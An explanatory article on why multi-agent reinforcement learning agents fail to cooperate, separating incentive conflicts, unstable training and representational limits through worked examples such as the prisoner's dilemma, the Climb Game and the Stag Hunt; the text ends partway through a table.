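# Why learned policies fail to cooperate: telling apart incentives, unstable training and limits of representation

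## Three explanations for failed cooperation

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes its situation, acts and receives a number as its reward. Over many rounds, it shifts its behaviour towards whatever has brought higher rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this at the same time in one environment, so each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Such problems arise in factory scheduling, autonomous driving and video games.

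Agents that learn side by side often settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated. Researchers usually offer one of three explanations: the rewards may favour selfish behaviour, the training may have been unstable, or the agents' neural network may have been unable to represent separately the behaviours that cooperation needs. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, frame the question this way for agents that all act through a single network, though each explanation predates their paper.

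### Two agents that learn at once

Two robots share a warehouse aisle. In each round, each robot either helps clear the aisle (cooperates) or leaves the work to the other (defects). A robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In this example, each robot observes only what both robots did in the previous round.

Many methods learn a policy by learning *action values*, or Q-values. An action value is the total future reward an agent can expect from taking a given action in a given situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard definition, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 ten rounds from now adds about 0.35. An agent with accurate action values can act without further planning by taking the action with the highest value.

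Q-learning estimates these values from experience. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, state the usual update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The maximum is over the actions a′ available to the agent in s′. Suppose a robot values clearing the aisle at 5. It clears the aisle, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a situation where it values the best action at 6. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and with α at 0.1 the estimate moves from 5 to 5.14.

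Two robots that remember one round face four situations and two actions, so each robot needs only eight values, one for each action in each situation. Larger problems have too many situations to list. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the list with a neural network that takes in the situation and outputs one value per action. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring these values closer to their targets. Two devices make training steadier. A *replay buffer* stores past transitions (situation, action, reward, next situation), and training draws random batches from it, which reuses each transition many times and breaks up runs of near-identical ones. A *target network*, a copy of the network that stays frozen between refreshes, supplies the values used to compute the targets. Without it, every update would also move the target. When both robots are learning, the buffer has a drawback, because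 old transitions show how the partner behaved before it changed.

An agent that always takes the best-looking action never finds out whether another is better, so it has to explore. Softmax exploration, or Boltzmann exploration, picks actions at random with a bias towards those of higher value. For two actions the rule comes down to

P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q_C − Q_D) / τ))

where Q_C and Q_D are the values of cooperating and defecting, their difference is the *action gap*, and τ is the *exploration temperature*. If cooperating looks better by 0.2, a robot at temperature 0.1 cooperates 88% of the time. At temperature 1 the same robot, with the same values, cooperates 55% of the time.

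The two robots can train separate networks or share one. Under *parameter sharing*, every transition from either robot changes the same weights. Gross and colleagues, who test both arrangements, write that a shared network learns more from the same data, while separate networks adapt better to each agent's role but need more resources with every agent added and usually take longer to train. Designers who share a network often add a label to each observation to identify the agent it comes from. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, all agents train one network from one buffer, and the label lets them take on different roles.

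### The prisoner's dilemma

The aisle is a prisoner's dilemma with the following rewards. Each cell gives the reward of the agent whose action is on the left.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1 | −D |
| **Agent defects** | 1 + D | 0 |

D is a number between 0 and 1 that measures both the temptation to defect on a cooperator and the loss from being exploited. A more general version uses a separate number for each, but Weng and Lee set them equal, so D alone determines how harsh the game is. Whatever the other agent does, defecting earns exactly D more than cooperating. Yet the two agents together earn 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

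Over many rounds, unlike in a single round, the better choice depends on the partner. Let D be 0.25 and γ be 0.9, and suppose the partner cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous action. Always cooperating gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while always defecting gives 1.25 in the first round and nothing after that. If the partner instead always defects, always cooperating gives −2.5 and always defecting gives 0. The payoff table is the same in both cases, so whether defection gives the higher return depends on how the partner's policy responds to the agent's past actions, and that policy keeps changing during training.

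### What each explanation claims

An *incentive conflict* exists when the payoff structure lets an agent gain by defecting, given how the others behave. On this account, nothing went wrong in training. The agents found a *best response*, the policy that earns an agent the most while the others' policies stay fixed, which was to defect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such conflict from miscoordination, in which agents with the same objective fail to coordinate their actions. The paper counts objectives as the same only if they are identical, as when two teammates win or lose a prize together. Two agents that each want a prize only one can win have merely symmetric objectives. When rewards are identical, no agent can gain at another's expense, so the failure must have another cause.

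*Optimisation instability* means training that diverges, oscillates or keeps drifting, so that the policy does not settle on a good solution even though one exists. Q-learning with a network is prone to it because it fits a flexible function, learns estimates from other estimates (the max term in the update), and learns from actions that some other policy chose, such as the older policies whose records fill the buffer. Sutton and Barto named this combination the deadly triad. Murphy recounts the classic demonstration, a toy problem with seven situations in which every reward is zero. Setting all the weights to zero gives the correct value everywhere, yet standard updates drive the weights towards infinity. The combination does not guarantee failure, however. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out that the original DQN agent had all three elements and still learned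 to play many Atari games.

The convergence guarantees for Q-learning assume a stationary environment, where the same action in the same situation keeps the same expected consequences. A second learner also causes trouble because its changing policy breaks that assumption. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) notes this problem in explaining why independent Q-learners fail to take turns. In the aisle, one robot may still be learning that its partner reciprocates when the partner stops doing so.

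A policy can fail to cooperate because of a *representational limit*, a limit on what its network can compute, observe or keep separate. These limits take three forms that behave differently, so each needs its own name.

With an *expressive limit*, no setting of the network's weights produces the cooperative policy. Suppose the robots should follow win-stay, lose-shift, which means cooperating if both did the same thing last round and defecting otherwise. Two robots following this rule keep cooperating, and they return to cooperation two rounds after a slip. Let x₁ and x₂ be the robots' last actions, with 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection. A network with no hidden layer computes an action gap g = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. To follow the rule, g must be positive at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the robots cooperate, and negative at (0, 1) and (1, 0), where they defect. Then g(0, 0) + g(1, 1) would be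 positive and g(0, 1) + g(1, 0) would be negative, but both sums equal w₁ + w₂ + 2b. No choice of weights can therefore produce the rule in this network, though a network with one hidden layer can represent it.

However, even this crude network can represent unconditional cooperation if its weights are zero and b is positive. So anyone who attributes defection in a prisoner's dilemma to a limit of representation needs to explain which conditional policy the agents needed and why the network could not compute it.

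With an *information limit*, a policy's input lacks what is needed to tell apart situations that call for different actions. The clearest case is a game that gives two agents a reward of 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. If both agents use one policy with the same input, and it picks the first action with probability p, they choose different actions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu et al., 2022) proves that a shared policy cannot learn the optimum in this game and that individual policies can. The shortfall grows quickly with the number of agents. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers n agents that earn a reward only when everyone in one fixed half picks one action and everyone in the other half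 picks the other. It proves that the best shared policy gets 2/2ⁿ of the optimum, which is an eighth with four agents.

A larger network does not help in this game, because identical inputs still give identical probabilities. Adding each agent's identity to its observation fixes the problem. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that one policy can then match every agent's own optimal policy.

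The one-half ceiling does not carry over to the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation there requires the same action from both agents. These results are therefore not a general warning about cooperation under parameter sharing, though people sometimes read them that way. An information limit is a different problem, which would arise in the aisle if a robot saw only that its partner cleared the aisle last round. The partner could be a reliable reciprocator or a habitual defector that happened to explore. The robot should act differently with each, but its input is the same for both.

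When a policy lacks an input it needs, no setting of its weights will work, so the definitions of expressive and information limits overlap. We can tell them apart by whether the fix is to change the network (an expressive limit) or its input (an information limit).

*Interference* is the remaining form. The network could represent the cooperative policy, but updates for one agent or situation undo those for another. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a ten-step version of a game that rewards agents for choosing different actions. Over ten training runs, two agents with separate networks averaged 0.88. Agents sharing one network without labels averaged 0.50, and adding labels raised that only to 0.64, although the shared weights could now represent a solution. The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between the agents' updates to those weights, which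 is negative when the updates oppose each other and zero when they are unrelated. When the network received both labels and observations, the updates opposed each other. When the researchers removed the observations and left only the labels, the opposition almost disappeared and the score rose, which should not happen if the network's problem was a lack of information.

### Where interference meets instability

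Expressive and information limits remain however well training goes. With interference, as with instability, good weights exist but training fails to reach them, so some researchers would not count interference as a representational limit. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung, 2026) studies tasks that pass through known phases, each with its own dynamics and goals. It compares one network that receives the phase as an input with a separate network for each phase, and proves that a single shared policy can reproduce any set of separate ones. The paper therefore calls any difference in performance a learning effect.

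Their experiments support this. In a simulation of high-altitude communications platforms, the shared network did worse as the number of phases grew, while the separate networks held steady. Widening the shared network did not close the gap, and neither did deepening it to four, six or eight layers; eight layers did worse than six. The updates did not conflict either. Their measured cosine similarity fell from 0.675 with two phases to 0.195 with twenty, close to what twenty mutually unrelated updates would give. Loussouarn and colleagues call this gradient dilution, in which each phase's signal makes up a smaller part of the sum even if no updates cancel. Methods designed to remove conflict between updates therefore failed to close the gap. Tessera and colleagues measured interference in the strict sense, where updates undo one another. Dilution is milder, but it also makes a shared network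 underperform separate ones.

Interference is still worth distinguishing from instability. Instability can affect a single agent with its own network, as the seven-situation example shows, whereas interference requires at least two agents or situations to share weights. With interference, opposing updates may also balance, so that the network settles on a compromise that suits neither robot while the training curves look healthy. The distinction does blur in practice. If one batch holds mostly the first robot's records and the next mostly the second's, the shared weights oscillate, which looks like instability. It is still more practical to class interference under representation, because the direct remedy is to change which agents share which weights.

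### What each explanation predicts

Low cooperation alone fits all three explanations, so an experimenter has to change something to tell them apart. Gross and colleagues, for example, define a coordination failure as one that arises from incompatible choices between agents rather than from one agent playing badly, but they concede that total reward, which they measure, cannot distinguish the two.

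| Explanation | Change the payoffs (lower D) | Change the training procedure | Change the architecture | Change the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive conflict | Cooperation rises once defecting stops paying | Steadier training leads to defection more reliably | No effect | No effect, unless agents can now reciprocate |
| Optimisation instability | No dependable effect | Smaller steps or a slower target network restore cooperation | Hard to predict; some designs steady the training | No dependable effect |
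| Expressive limit | No effect while cooperation needs the same policy | No effect | A more expressive network restores cooperation; separate copies of the old one do not | Helps only if it makes the rule easier to compute |
| Information limit | No effect while the same situations need telling apart | No effect | Extra size does not help; separate networks do if the missing item is the agent's identity | Adding the missing item restores cooperation |
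| Interference | Little effect, unless the agents' needs move closer together | Reconciling the updates may help in part | Separate networks restore cooperation; a larger shared one may not | Labels help where roles differ, but may not be enough |

Several cells in the table need qualification. Lowering D reduces the one-round gain from defecting but does not eliminate it until D reaches zero, so the prediction for an incentive conflict is precise only if we know how the partner responds to past actions. A richer input can change the incentives as well as the information. For example, letting a robot see its partner's last action enables it to reciprocate, and reciprocity can make cooperation the best response. The table also lists separate networks as a remedy in two rows. Some failures, such as a clash between two equally good conventions, fit none of the rows.

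The diagnosis matters because each cause needs a different remedy. For conflict, Hammond and colleagues survey ways for agents to reward or sanction one another and to make credible commitments. These don't help a robot whose input does not distinguish a reciprocator from a defector that happened to look cooperative in one round. The eight-layer result suggests that a larger network does little to fix interference, and it takes more computation to train. Better training is the wrong remedy people are most likely to try, because it seems harmless. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems become more capable, but they warn that greater capability may make outcomes worse under conflict. If two robots' best response is to defect, more stable training makes them more likely to learn to leave the aisle uncleared.

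## Simple games in which one cause acts alone

Incentives, learning dynamics and limits of representation can each prevent cooperation alone. Small games show this most clearly, because the numbers are easy to check by hand and the setup can exclude a cause in advance. For example, giving all agents the same reward removes any conflict between their incentives, and keeping each agent's action values in a table with one entry per action rules out a weak network as the cause.

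### Incentives: the prisoner's dilemma

In a single round of the warehouse dilemma, defecting earns D more than cooperating no matter what the partner does. Game theorists say that defection *dominates* cooperation. Two robots that learn to defect in this game have learned correctly, so neither more stable training nor a better network would change the outcome.

Repetition changes the sums if the robots remember what happened. Under a rule called *grim trigger*, a robot cooperates until its partner defects once, and then it defects for ever. Against such a partner, constant cooperation earns 1 in every round, so with discount factor γ the return is

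1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

A robot that defects in the first round earns 1 + D, and after that it can earn no more than 0 in any round. Defecting later only postpones the same choice. Cooperation is therefore a best response if

1 / (1 − γ) ≥ 1 + D, or equivalently γ ≥ D / (1 + D)

At D = 0.25, the threshold is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. When γ = 0.1, cooperating returns 1.11 and defecting returns 1.25. No other threat works at a lower discount factor, because a robot can always secure at least 0 by defecting. So below 0.2, constant mutual cooperation is never a pair of best responses, whatever rules the robots follow.

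In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), the payoffs are 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, so the same comparison gives a threshold of one half for the discount factor γ. Garrido-Merchán warns that an experimenter who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 has measured this threshold and learned nothing about the algorithm. In a repeated dilemma, the discount factor is part of the incentives, even though it looks like a training setting.

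Cooperation can require more patience when punishment is milder. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, punishes a single defection for a single round. With Garrido-Merchán's payoffs and γ at 0.6, a robot facing tit-for-tat earns 7.5 by always cooperating, 6.5 by always defecting and 7.81 by alternating between the two, so it alternates. Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation with these payoffs only once γ reaches two thirds. In the warehouse game, tit-for-tat and grim trigger have the same threshold. A robot that defects once against tit-for-tat gains D, but to restore cooperation it must cooperate in the next round while its partner defects, earning 1 + D less than under steady cooperation. It breaks even when γ(1 + D) = D. Win-stay, lose-shift is milder, since both robots defect for one round after a defection and then resume cooperating. The defector gains D and then loses only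 1, so γ must be at least D, which is 0.25, compared with 0.2 for the other two rules.

All these rules depend on memory. A policy that ignores the past cannot punish anyone, and two such policies can sustain only mutual defection. Garrido-Merchán therefore argues that comparing a network with memory to one without, on a repeated dilemma, compares the available policies rather than the learning rules. Memory stops helping when both robots know which round is last. Neither can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

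Clearing the threshold does not make defection a mistake, either. Against a partner that always defects, always defecting is the best response at every γ. Above the threshold the game therefore has both a good and a bad *equilibrium*, meaning a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. Suppose a robot's partner follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Following grim trigger itself earns the robot p / (1 − γ) − (1 − p)D on average, and always defecting earns p(1 + D). Grim trigger does better if

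p > D(1 − γ) / γ

With D at 0.25 and γ at 0.9, a 3% chance of meeting a reciprocator is enough for the robot to cooperate. With γ at 0.3, still above the threshold of 0.2, the robot needs a 58% chance, so it would defect against a partner equally likely to be of either type. Incentives fully explain steady defection only when γ is below the threshold. Above it, we also have to explain why the agents ended up in the worse equilibrium.

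### Learning dynamics: the Climb Game

The Climb Game has the same problem without the conflict of interest. All agents share one reward, and each chooses among three actions without seeing the others' choices. *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2019) uses a version for n agents in which the reward is n if everyone chooses the best action, 0 if only some do, and n/2 if nobody does. With three agents, the rewards are 3, 0 and 1.5.

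Each agent keeps a table of three values, one for each action, and moves the value of its chosen action towards the reward it receives. Early in training, its two partners choose more or less at random. The best action is then rewarded only if both partners also pick it, which happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so its average reward is 3 × 1/9 = 0.33. Either of the other two actions is rewarded if neither partner picks the best one, which happens with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so each has an average reward of 1.5 × 4/9 = 0.67. These values are accurate for partners that behave randomly, but they lead the agents to abandon the action that would have been best for all of them.

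The process then reinforces itself. If each partner picks the best action with probability q, that action earns an average reward of 3q² and a safe action earns 1.5(1 − q)². The best action earns more only if q exceeds 0.41, but partners that choose at random start at 0.33. When q has fallen to 0.1, the best action averages 0.03 and a safe one 1.22. Once every agent plays safe, none has a reason to switch alone, because its reward would fall from 1.5 to 0.

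The problem gets worse as the team grows. With two agents, the best action and the safe ones would each be worth 0.67 on average against a random partner. With three agents, a safe action is worth twice as much as the best one against random partners. Each further agent doubles that ratio, which reaches 16 in the six-agent game that Castellini and colleagues studied.

This failure, called *relative overgeneralisation*, occurs when a worse solution looks better to the learners because its actions do well on average against arbitrary partners. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019) describes learners as drawn to wide but suboptimal peaks in reward, where they are more likely to coordinate.

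The original two-agent game, from Claus and Boutilier in 1998, has harsher penalties. The best pair of actions gives both agents a reward of 11, but if one agent chooses the best action and the other chooses the second-best, both receive −30. Against a random partner, the three actions have average rewards of −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat ran ordinary Q-learning on this game 500 times with the best exploration schedule they could find, and only 16% of runs ended on the best pair (*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, 2012). Each agent's table of three values could represent the right choice in every run.

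Policy gradient methods have the same problem as Q-learning. They directly adjust each action's probability in proportion to how well the action does, and Wei, Wicke and colleagues (2018) show in *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* that this measure is also an average over the partners' behaviour. They find the same weakness in MADDPG, even though its central value network sees every agent's action during training. MADDPG evaluates an agent's action alongside partner actions drawn from the replay buffer, but it would need to use the partners' best actions instead.

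In relative overgeneralisation, the true averages mislead the agents, so more data does not help. In the Climb Game, a more representative sample would only give the agents more precise estimates of 0.33 and 0.67. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) describes a different failure, in which the expected update points towards the better solution but the combinations of actions in a finite sample can push the agents towards the worse one. The paper's remedy is to coordinate which actions the agents sample.

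### Lenient and hysteretic learning

The usual remedies make agents respond less to bad outcomes, because a partner's exploration caused many of them. *Distributed Q-learning* goes furthest. It raises an estimate after a good outcome but never lowers it after a bad one. In the three-agent Climb Game, its estimates would soon reach 3 for the best action and 1.5 for the safe ones, which ranks them correctly.

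*Hysteretic learning* uses two learning rates, a larger one when a reward exceeds the estimate and a smaller one when it falls short. Matignon and colleagues set the smaller rate to a tenth of the larger in their two-agent climbing game, and all 500 runs found the best pair. The three-agent game shows why such a ratio can work. Against random partners, the estimate Q of the best action settles near the point where upward and downward steps balance:

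1/9 × (3 − Q) = 8/9 × 1/10 × Q

This gives Q = 1.67 for the best action. The same calculation gives 1.33 for a safe action, which pays 1.5 in four cases out of nine, so the best action now leads. With these payoffs, it leads only when the smaller rate is below about 18% of the larger, so a mildly optimistic agent would still make the wrong choice.

*Lenient learning* begins with nearly complete optimism and gives it up gradually. It came from work on evolutionary algorithms, and Palmer, Bloembergen and colleagues (2018), in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to deep Q-networks. Each action in each situation has a leniency temperature T, which is separate from the exploration temperature and falls every time the agent uses the action. When a result is worse than expected, the agent ignores it with probability

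1 − exp(−K × T)

where K is a constant. With K at 2, an agent ignores 86% of disappointing results when T is 1 and 18% when T has fallen to 0.1. Good results always count. The early optimism keeps the best action in play long enough for the partners to adopt it too. In the three-agent game, once each partner chooses it more than 41% of the time, an ordinary average favours it as well and the agent no longer needs to be lenient.

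Optimistic agents can choose the wrong actions when rewards are random. In one variant of the climbing game, the second-best pair of actions gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 7. An agent that remembers only the best outcome prefers this pair to the best one, which always gives 11. In Matignon and colleagues' experiments, distributed Q-learning found the best pair in 7% of runs on this variant, down from 100% on the original game. Hysteretic learning found it in 82% of runs on the same variant, but never when every reward was random.

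Garrido-Merchán regards all such remedies as ways of selecting an equilibrium, a useful description because they change which equilibrium the agents reach without changing the payoffs. Garrido-Merchán also holds that the averaging calculation justifies these remedies and that no convergence theorem does. This is too strong for distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proved optimal for cooperative games without randomness. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that agents that maximize only average reward settle where a partner's mistake reduces the reward only slightly, while an optimistic update leads them to accept the risk of coordinating on something better.

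The same problem occurs in larger environments. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls built a version of the Climb Game in which two simulated firefighters move around a grid and make one irrevocable choice that decides the outcome. Lenient and hysteretic agents mostly learned good joint policies when they could see each other choose, but settled on worse ones when they could not. A third algorithm, which discards episodes whose rewards suggest that the agents failed to coordinate, consistently found the best joint policy in both layouts. The agents therefore had enough information to coordinate even when the choice was hidden, though hiding it made learning harder. This shows that an extra observation can fix a failure to cooperate even when the agents could have learned to cooperate without it.

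### Why "instability" is the wrong word

Agents affected by relative overgeneralisation show no signs of optimisation instability. Their value estimates settle, their behaviour stops changing, and each plays a best response to the others.

Matignon and colleagues found both kinds of failure in their experiments. In a six-state game with a penalty of 100 for miscoordination, Q-learning reached the best outcome in 6% of runs and settled on the safe but inferior outcome in the other 94%. In a pursuit game where two predators must corner a prey, Q-learning's policies never became stable. Reward was disappointing in both games, but only the second failure should be called instability.

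Their survey makes finer distinctions, listing five obstacles to coordination among independent learners that share a reward. The last column of the table adds how each would tend to appear in training.

| Obstacle | What goes wrong | Likely appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-selection | Several equally good solutions exist, and agents choose parts of different ones | A clash that may persist or may resolve by chance |
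| Non-stationarity | Partners keep learning, so the same action leads to different results over time | Estimates that drift |
| Stochasticity | An agent cannot tell random rewards from changes in its partners' behaviour | Noisy estimates, or steady overvaluation by optimists |
| Alter-exploration | One agent's exploratory actions lead the others to change policies that were working | Good behaviour that appears and then falls apart |
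| Shadowed equilibrium | Straying from the best solution costs more than straying from a worse one | Smooth convergence to the worse solution |

Non-stationarity (which Palmer, Savani and Tuyls call the moving target problem) and alter-exploration fit the ordinary meaning of instability. Alter-exploration grows quickly with team size. If each agent explores 5% of the time, at least one of ten agents is exploring in 40% of rounds. Relative overgeneralisation usually occurs in games with a shadowed equilibrium, but the two are not quite the same. In the three-agent Climb Game, average rewards still mislead the learners, yet the game falls just outside the survey's formal definition of a shadowed equilibrium because an agent that picks the wrong action gets 0 whether it strays from the best solution or from a safe one.

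The word used for this failure affects which remedy people try. Smaller learning steps help when estimates fluctuate, but while partners behave randomly, smaller steps only make a misleading average more precise. Changes to exploration can matter far more. In another two-agent game, two solutions each give a reward of 10, mixing them gives −100, and a safe alternative gives 2. Matignon and colleagues varied only how fast the exploration temperature fell, and Q-learning's success rate ranged from 0% to 97% with the same payoffs and tabular representation. The failure is therefore a training problem, but it can occur even when the learning curve is smooth.

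A check for best responses also can't separate this failure from an incentive conflict, because agents that play safe in the Climb Game pass it just as defectors do in the prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ at the cooperative outcome. When both robots cooperate in a single round of the dilemma, either one gains D by switching, whereas when all three agents choose the best action in the Climb Game, any agent that switches loses 3.

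### Representation: the different-actions game

The game that rewards two agents only for choosing different actions rules out conflicting incentives and unstable training as causes of failure. Both agents receive the same reward, so their incentives agree. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that two separate policies can learn an optimal solution by policy gradient, so training is not the obstacle either. A slight preference in one agent is enough to start this learning. If one agent picks the first action 60% of the time, the other earns 0.6 on average from the second action and 0.4 from the first. It therefore moves towards the second action, which strengthens the first agent's preference for the first.

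A single shared policy without agent identities cannot begin this process, because any lean applies to both agents at once. If the policy picks the first action with probability p, rewriting the success rate shows where the ceiling of one half comes from:

2p(1 − p) = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)²

The squared term is never negative, so the success rate cannot exceed one half, and it reaches one half only when the policy chooses each action with probability one half. A policy that always chooses the same action never succeeds. Two agents that share one set of action values and always take the higher-valued action will therefore score 0, however long they train.

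The ceiling applies to the success rate, so the maximum score depends on the payoffs. Tessera and colleagues use a version that still pays 0.5 when the actions match, and they prove that a shared policy can score at most 0.75, the same as a coin toss. Their unlabelled shared network averaged 0.50 in the ten-step game, which is the score for matching every time, so the ceiling does not fully explain its low score.

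The argument also assumes that both agents receive the same input when they choose. Over repeated rounds, a shared policy can exceed the one-half ceiling if each agent's input lists its own last action first and its partner's second. Each agent can then toss a coin until the two actions differ, and repeat its own last action from then on. The chance of still failing halves each round, so over ten rounds the agents fail about once on average and succeed in about 90% of rounds, with one network and no identity labels. Explaining a result by the one-half ceiling therefore requires checking what the agents could observe.

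*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that no *value decomposition* method can represent the payoffs of this same game, even with a separate network for each agent. These methods learn a value for the team's joint action by combining separate values for each agent, under the rule that the agents' individual best actions must together make up the best joint action. If the first agent values one action above the other, the rule excludes an equally good solution in which it takes the other. If both agents are indifferent, all four combinations of actions are rated equally good. In the paper's experiments, three well-known methods failed to fit the payoffs.

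Yet a method can represent the payoffs incorrectly and still produce good actions. If the first agent values the first action more and the second agent values the second, they choose different actions and earn 1 every time, although the combined values wrongly rank swapping their actions as worse. The theorem therefore does not establish an expressive limit, which would require that no weights produce the cooperative policy.

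## How exploration changes which action pays

The thresholds for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma assume that partners follow their rules exactly, but agents in training explore, and a partner that sometimes acts at random reciprocates less reliably. Raising the exploration temperature may therefore change which action yields the higher return, even when the payoff table is fixed.

Weng and Lee find that cooperation falls as exploration rises even when the payoffs stay the same, and they conclude that this rules out "a simple equilibrium shift". That would follow only if the equilibria depended on the payoffs alone. Weng and Lee overlook the possibility that exploration also shifts the equilibria.

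### Exploration in a single round

As an illustration, take one round of the warehouse game with D at 0.25, where an agent with accurate values has an action gap of −0.25. Under softmax exploration it cooperates with probability

1 / (1 + exp(0.25 / τ))

which is 7.6% at temperature 0.1 and 43.8% at temperature 1. Exploration raises cooperation here, towards a ceiling of 50%, simply because the agent chooses more randomly.

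Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) prove in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* that softmax Q-learners in a one-round prisoner's dilemma have a single rest point at any positive temperature and always converge to it. So exploration can destroy cooperation by changing incentives only in games where the partner's behaviour affects which action is better, such as repeated dilemmas and games with more than one equilibrium.

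### Smooth Q-learning and its rest points

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study such games with an idealised learner. Each agent plays many rounds with fixed action probabilities before adjusting them, so luck averages out and learning becomes a smooth flow. There is no neural network, and the agents do not remember earlier rounds. If xᵢ is the probability of action i, and rᵢ is its expected reward against the others' current behaviour, then *smooth Q-learning* follows

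ẋᵢ / xᵢ = β (rᵢ − r̄) − α (ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ)

The left side is the proportional rate at which the probability grows. The first term on the right raises the probability of actions that earn more than the agent's average reward r̄. The second term pushes the probabilities back towards equality, because it is positive for rarely used actions. The exploration rate δ = α/β acts as the exploration temperature.

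Learning stops when the two terms cancel for every action, which happens when

xᵢ = exp(rᵢ / δ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / δ)

This is the softmax rule with true expected rewards in place of estimates. Each agent's expected rewards depend on the other agents' probabilities, so the rule has to hold for all agents at once. Policies that meet this condition form a *quantal response equilibrium*, which economists introduced to describe players who make mistakes, but less often when they would lose more reward. According to *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021), such an equilibrium exists in every game at any positive exploration rate. These equilibria coincide with Nash equilibria when there is no exploration, and every agent chooses almost uniformly when exploration is very high.

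Leonardos and Piliouras prove that smooth Q-learners behave exactly like learners that do not explore but receive a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus is the exploration rate δ times the entropy of the agent's policy, a measure of randomness that is 0 when the agent always chooses the same action and 0.69 when it tosses a coin. In the single-round example, tossing a coin earns 0.125 less than always defecting. The bonus for tossing a coin is 0.07 when δ is 0.1, which is too small to close that gap, but 0.69 when δ is 1, which makes tossing a coin better than always defecting.

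The same paper proves that learning converges in *weighted potential games*. In these games, when one agent switches action, its reward changes by a fixed positive multiple of the change in a function called the potential, which is the same for all agents. Games with a shared reward qualify, as does the single-round warehouse game, where the potential is D times the number of defectors. To prove convergence, Leonardos and Piliouras add each agent's entropy, weighted by its exploration rate, to the potential and show that this total keeps rising until the agents reach quantal response equilibria. Smooth Q-learning therefore never oscillates for ever or diverges in these games, so neither can explain a bad outcome.

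### When an equilibrium disappears

Their Stag Hunt shows how a bad outcome can still arise. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Each earns 3 if both hunt stag and 1.5 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter earns 0 and the hare hunter earns 2. When the partner hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag earns 2.5q − 1.5 more on average than hunting hare, so stag is the better choice only if q is above 0.6. Without exploration, it is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare.

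With exploration, the rest points solve

ln(q / (1 − q)) = (2.5q − 1.5) / δ

At δ = 0.3, both agents hunt stag about 95% of the time in one stable solution and less than 1% of the time in another. The first solution disappears at a δ of about 0.36, where the agents still hunt stag 82% of the time. Past that point, each agent's randomness weakens the other's reason to hunt stag, which makes the other less reliable in turn, until both hunt hare almost all the time. At δ = 0.4, the agents hunt stag about 3% of the time in the only remaining stable solution. This is a *bifurcation*, an abrupt change in the number or stability of rest points as a setting changes smoothly.

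The agents keep hunting hare when exploration is reduced again, because the hare solution exists at every lower rate, down to zero. Leonardos and Piliouras started simulated agents near the stag equilibrium, raised exploration and then lowered it to zero, and the agents ended up hunting hare. They also found that enough exploration by just one of the two agents has the same effect. The outcome therefore depends on the whole history of exploration, not only the final rate.

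In symmetric two-action games like this one, the equilibrium that remains under high exploration is the *risk-dominant* one, whose action earns more against a partner that chooses each action half the time. Against such a partner, hunting hare earns 1.75 on average and hunting stag earns 1.5. Kianercy and Galstyan use different rewards, with which stag earns 3 against the same partner and hare earns 2.5. In their version, only the stag equilibrium remains under high exploration, so exploration can also favor cooperation.

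Leonardos and Piliouras prove that both effects can be arbitrarily large. For any number M, they construct a game with these rewards for the agent whose action is on the left:

| | Partner chooses first action | Partner chooses second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses first action** | 2M | 0 |
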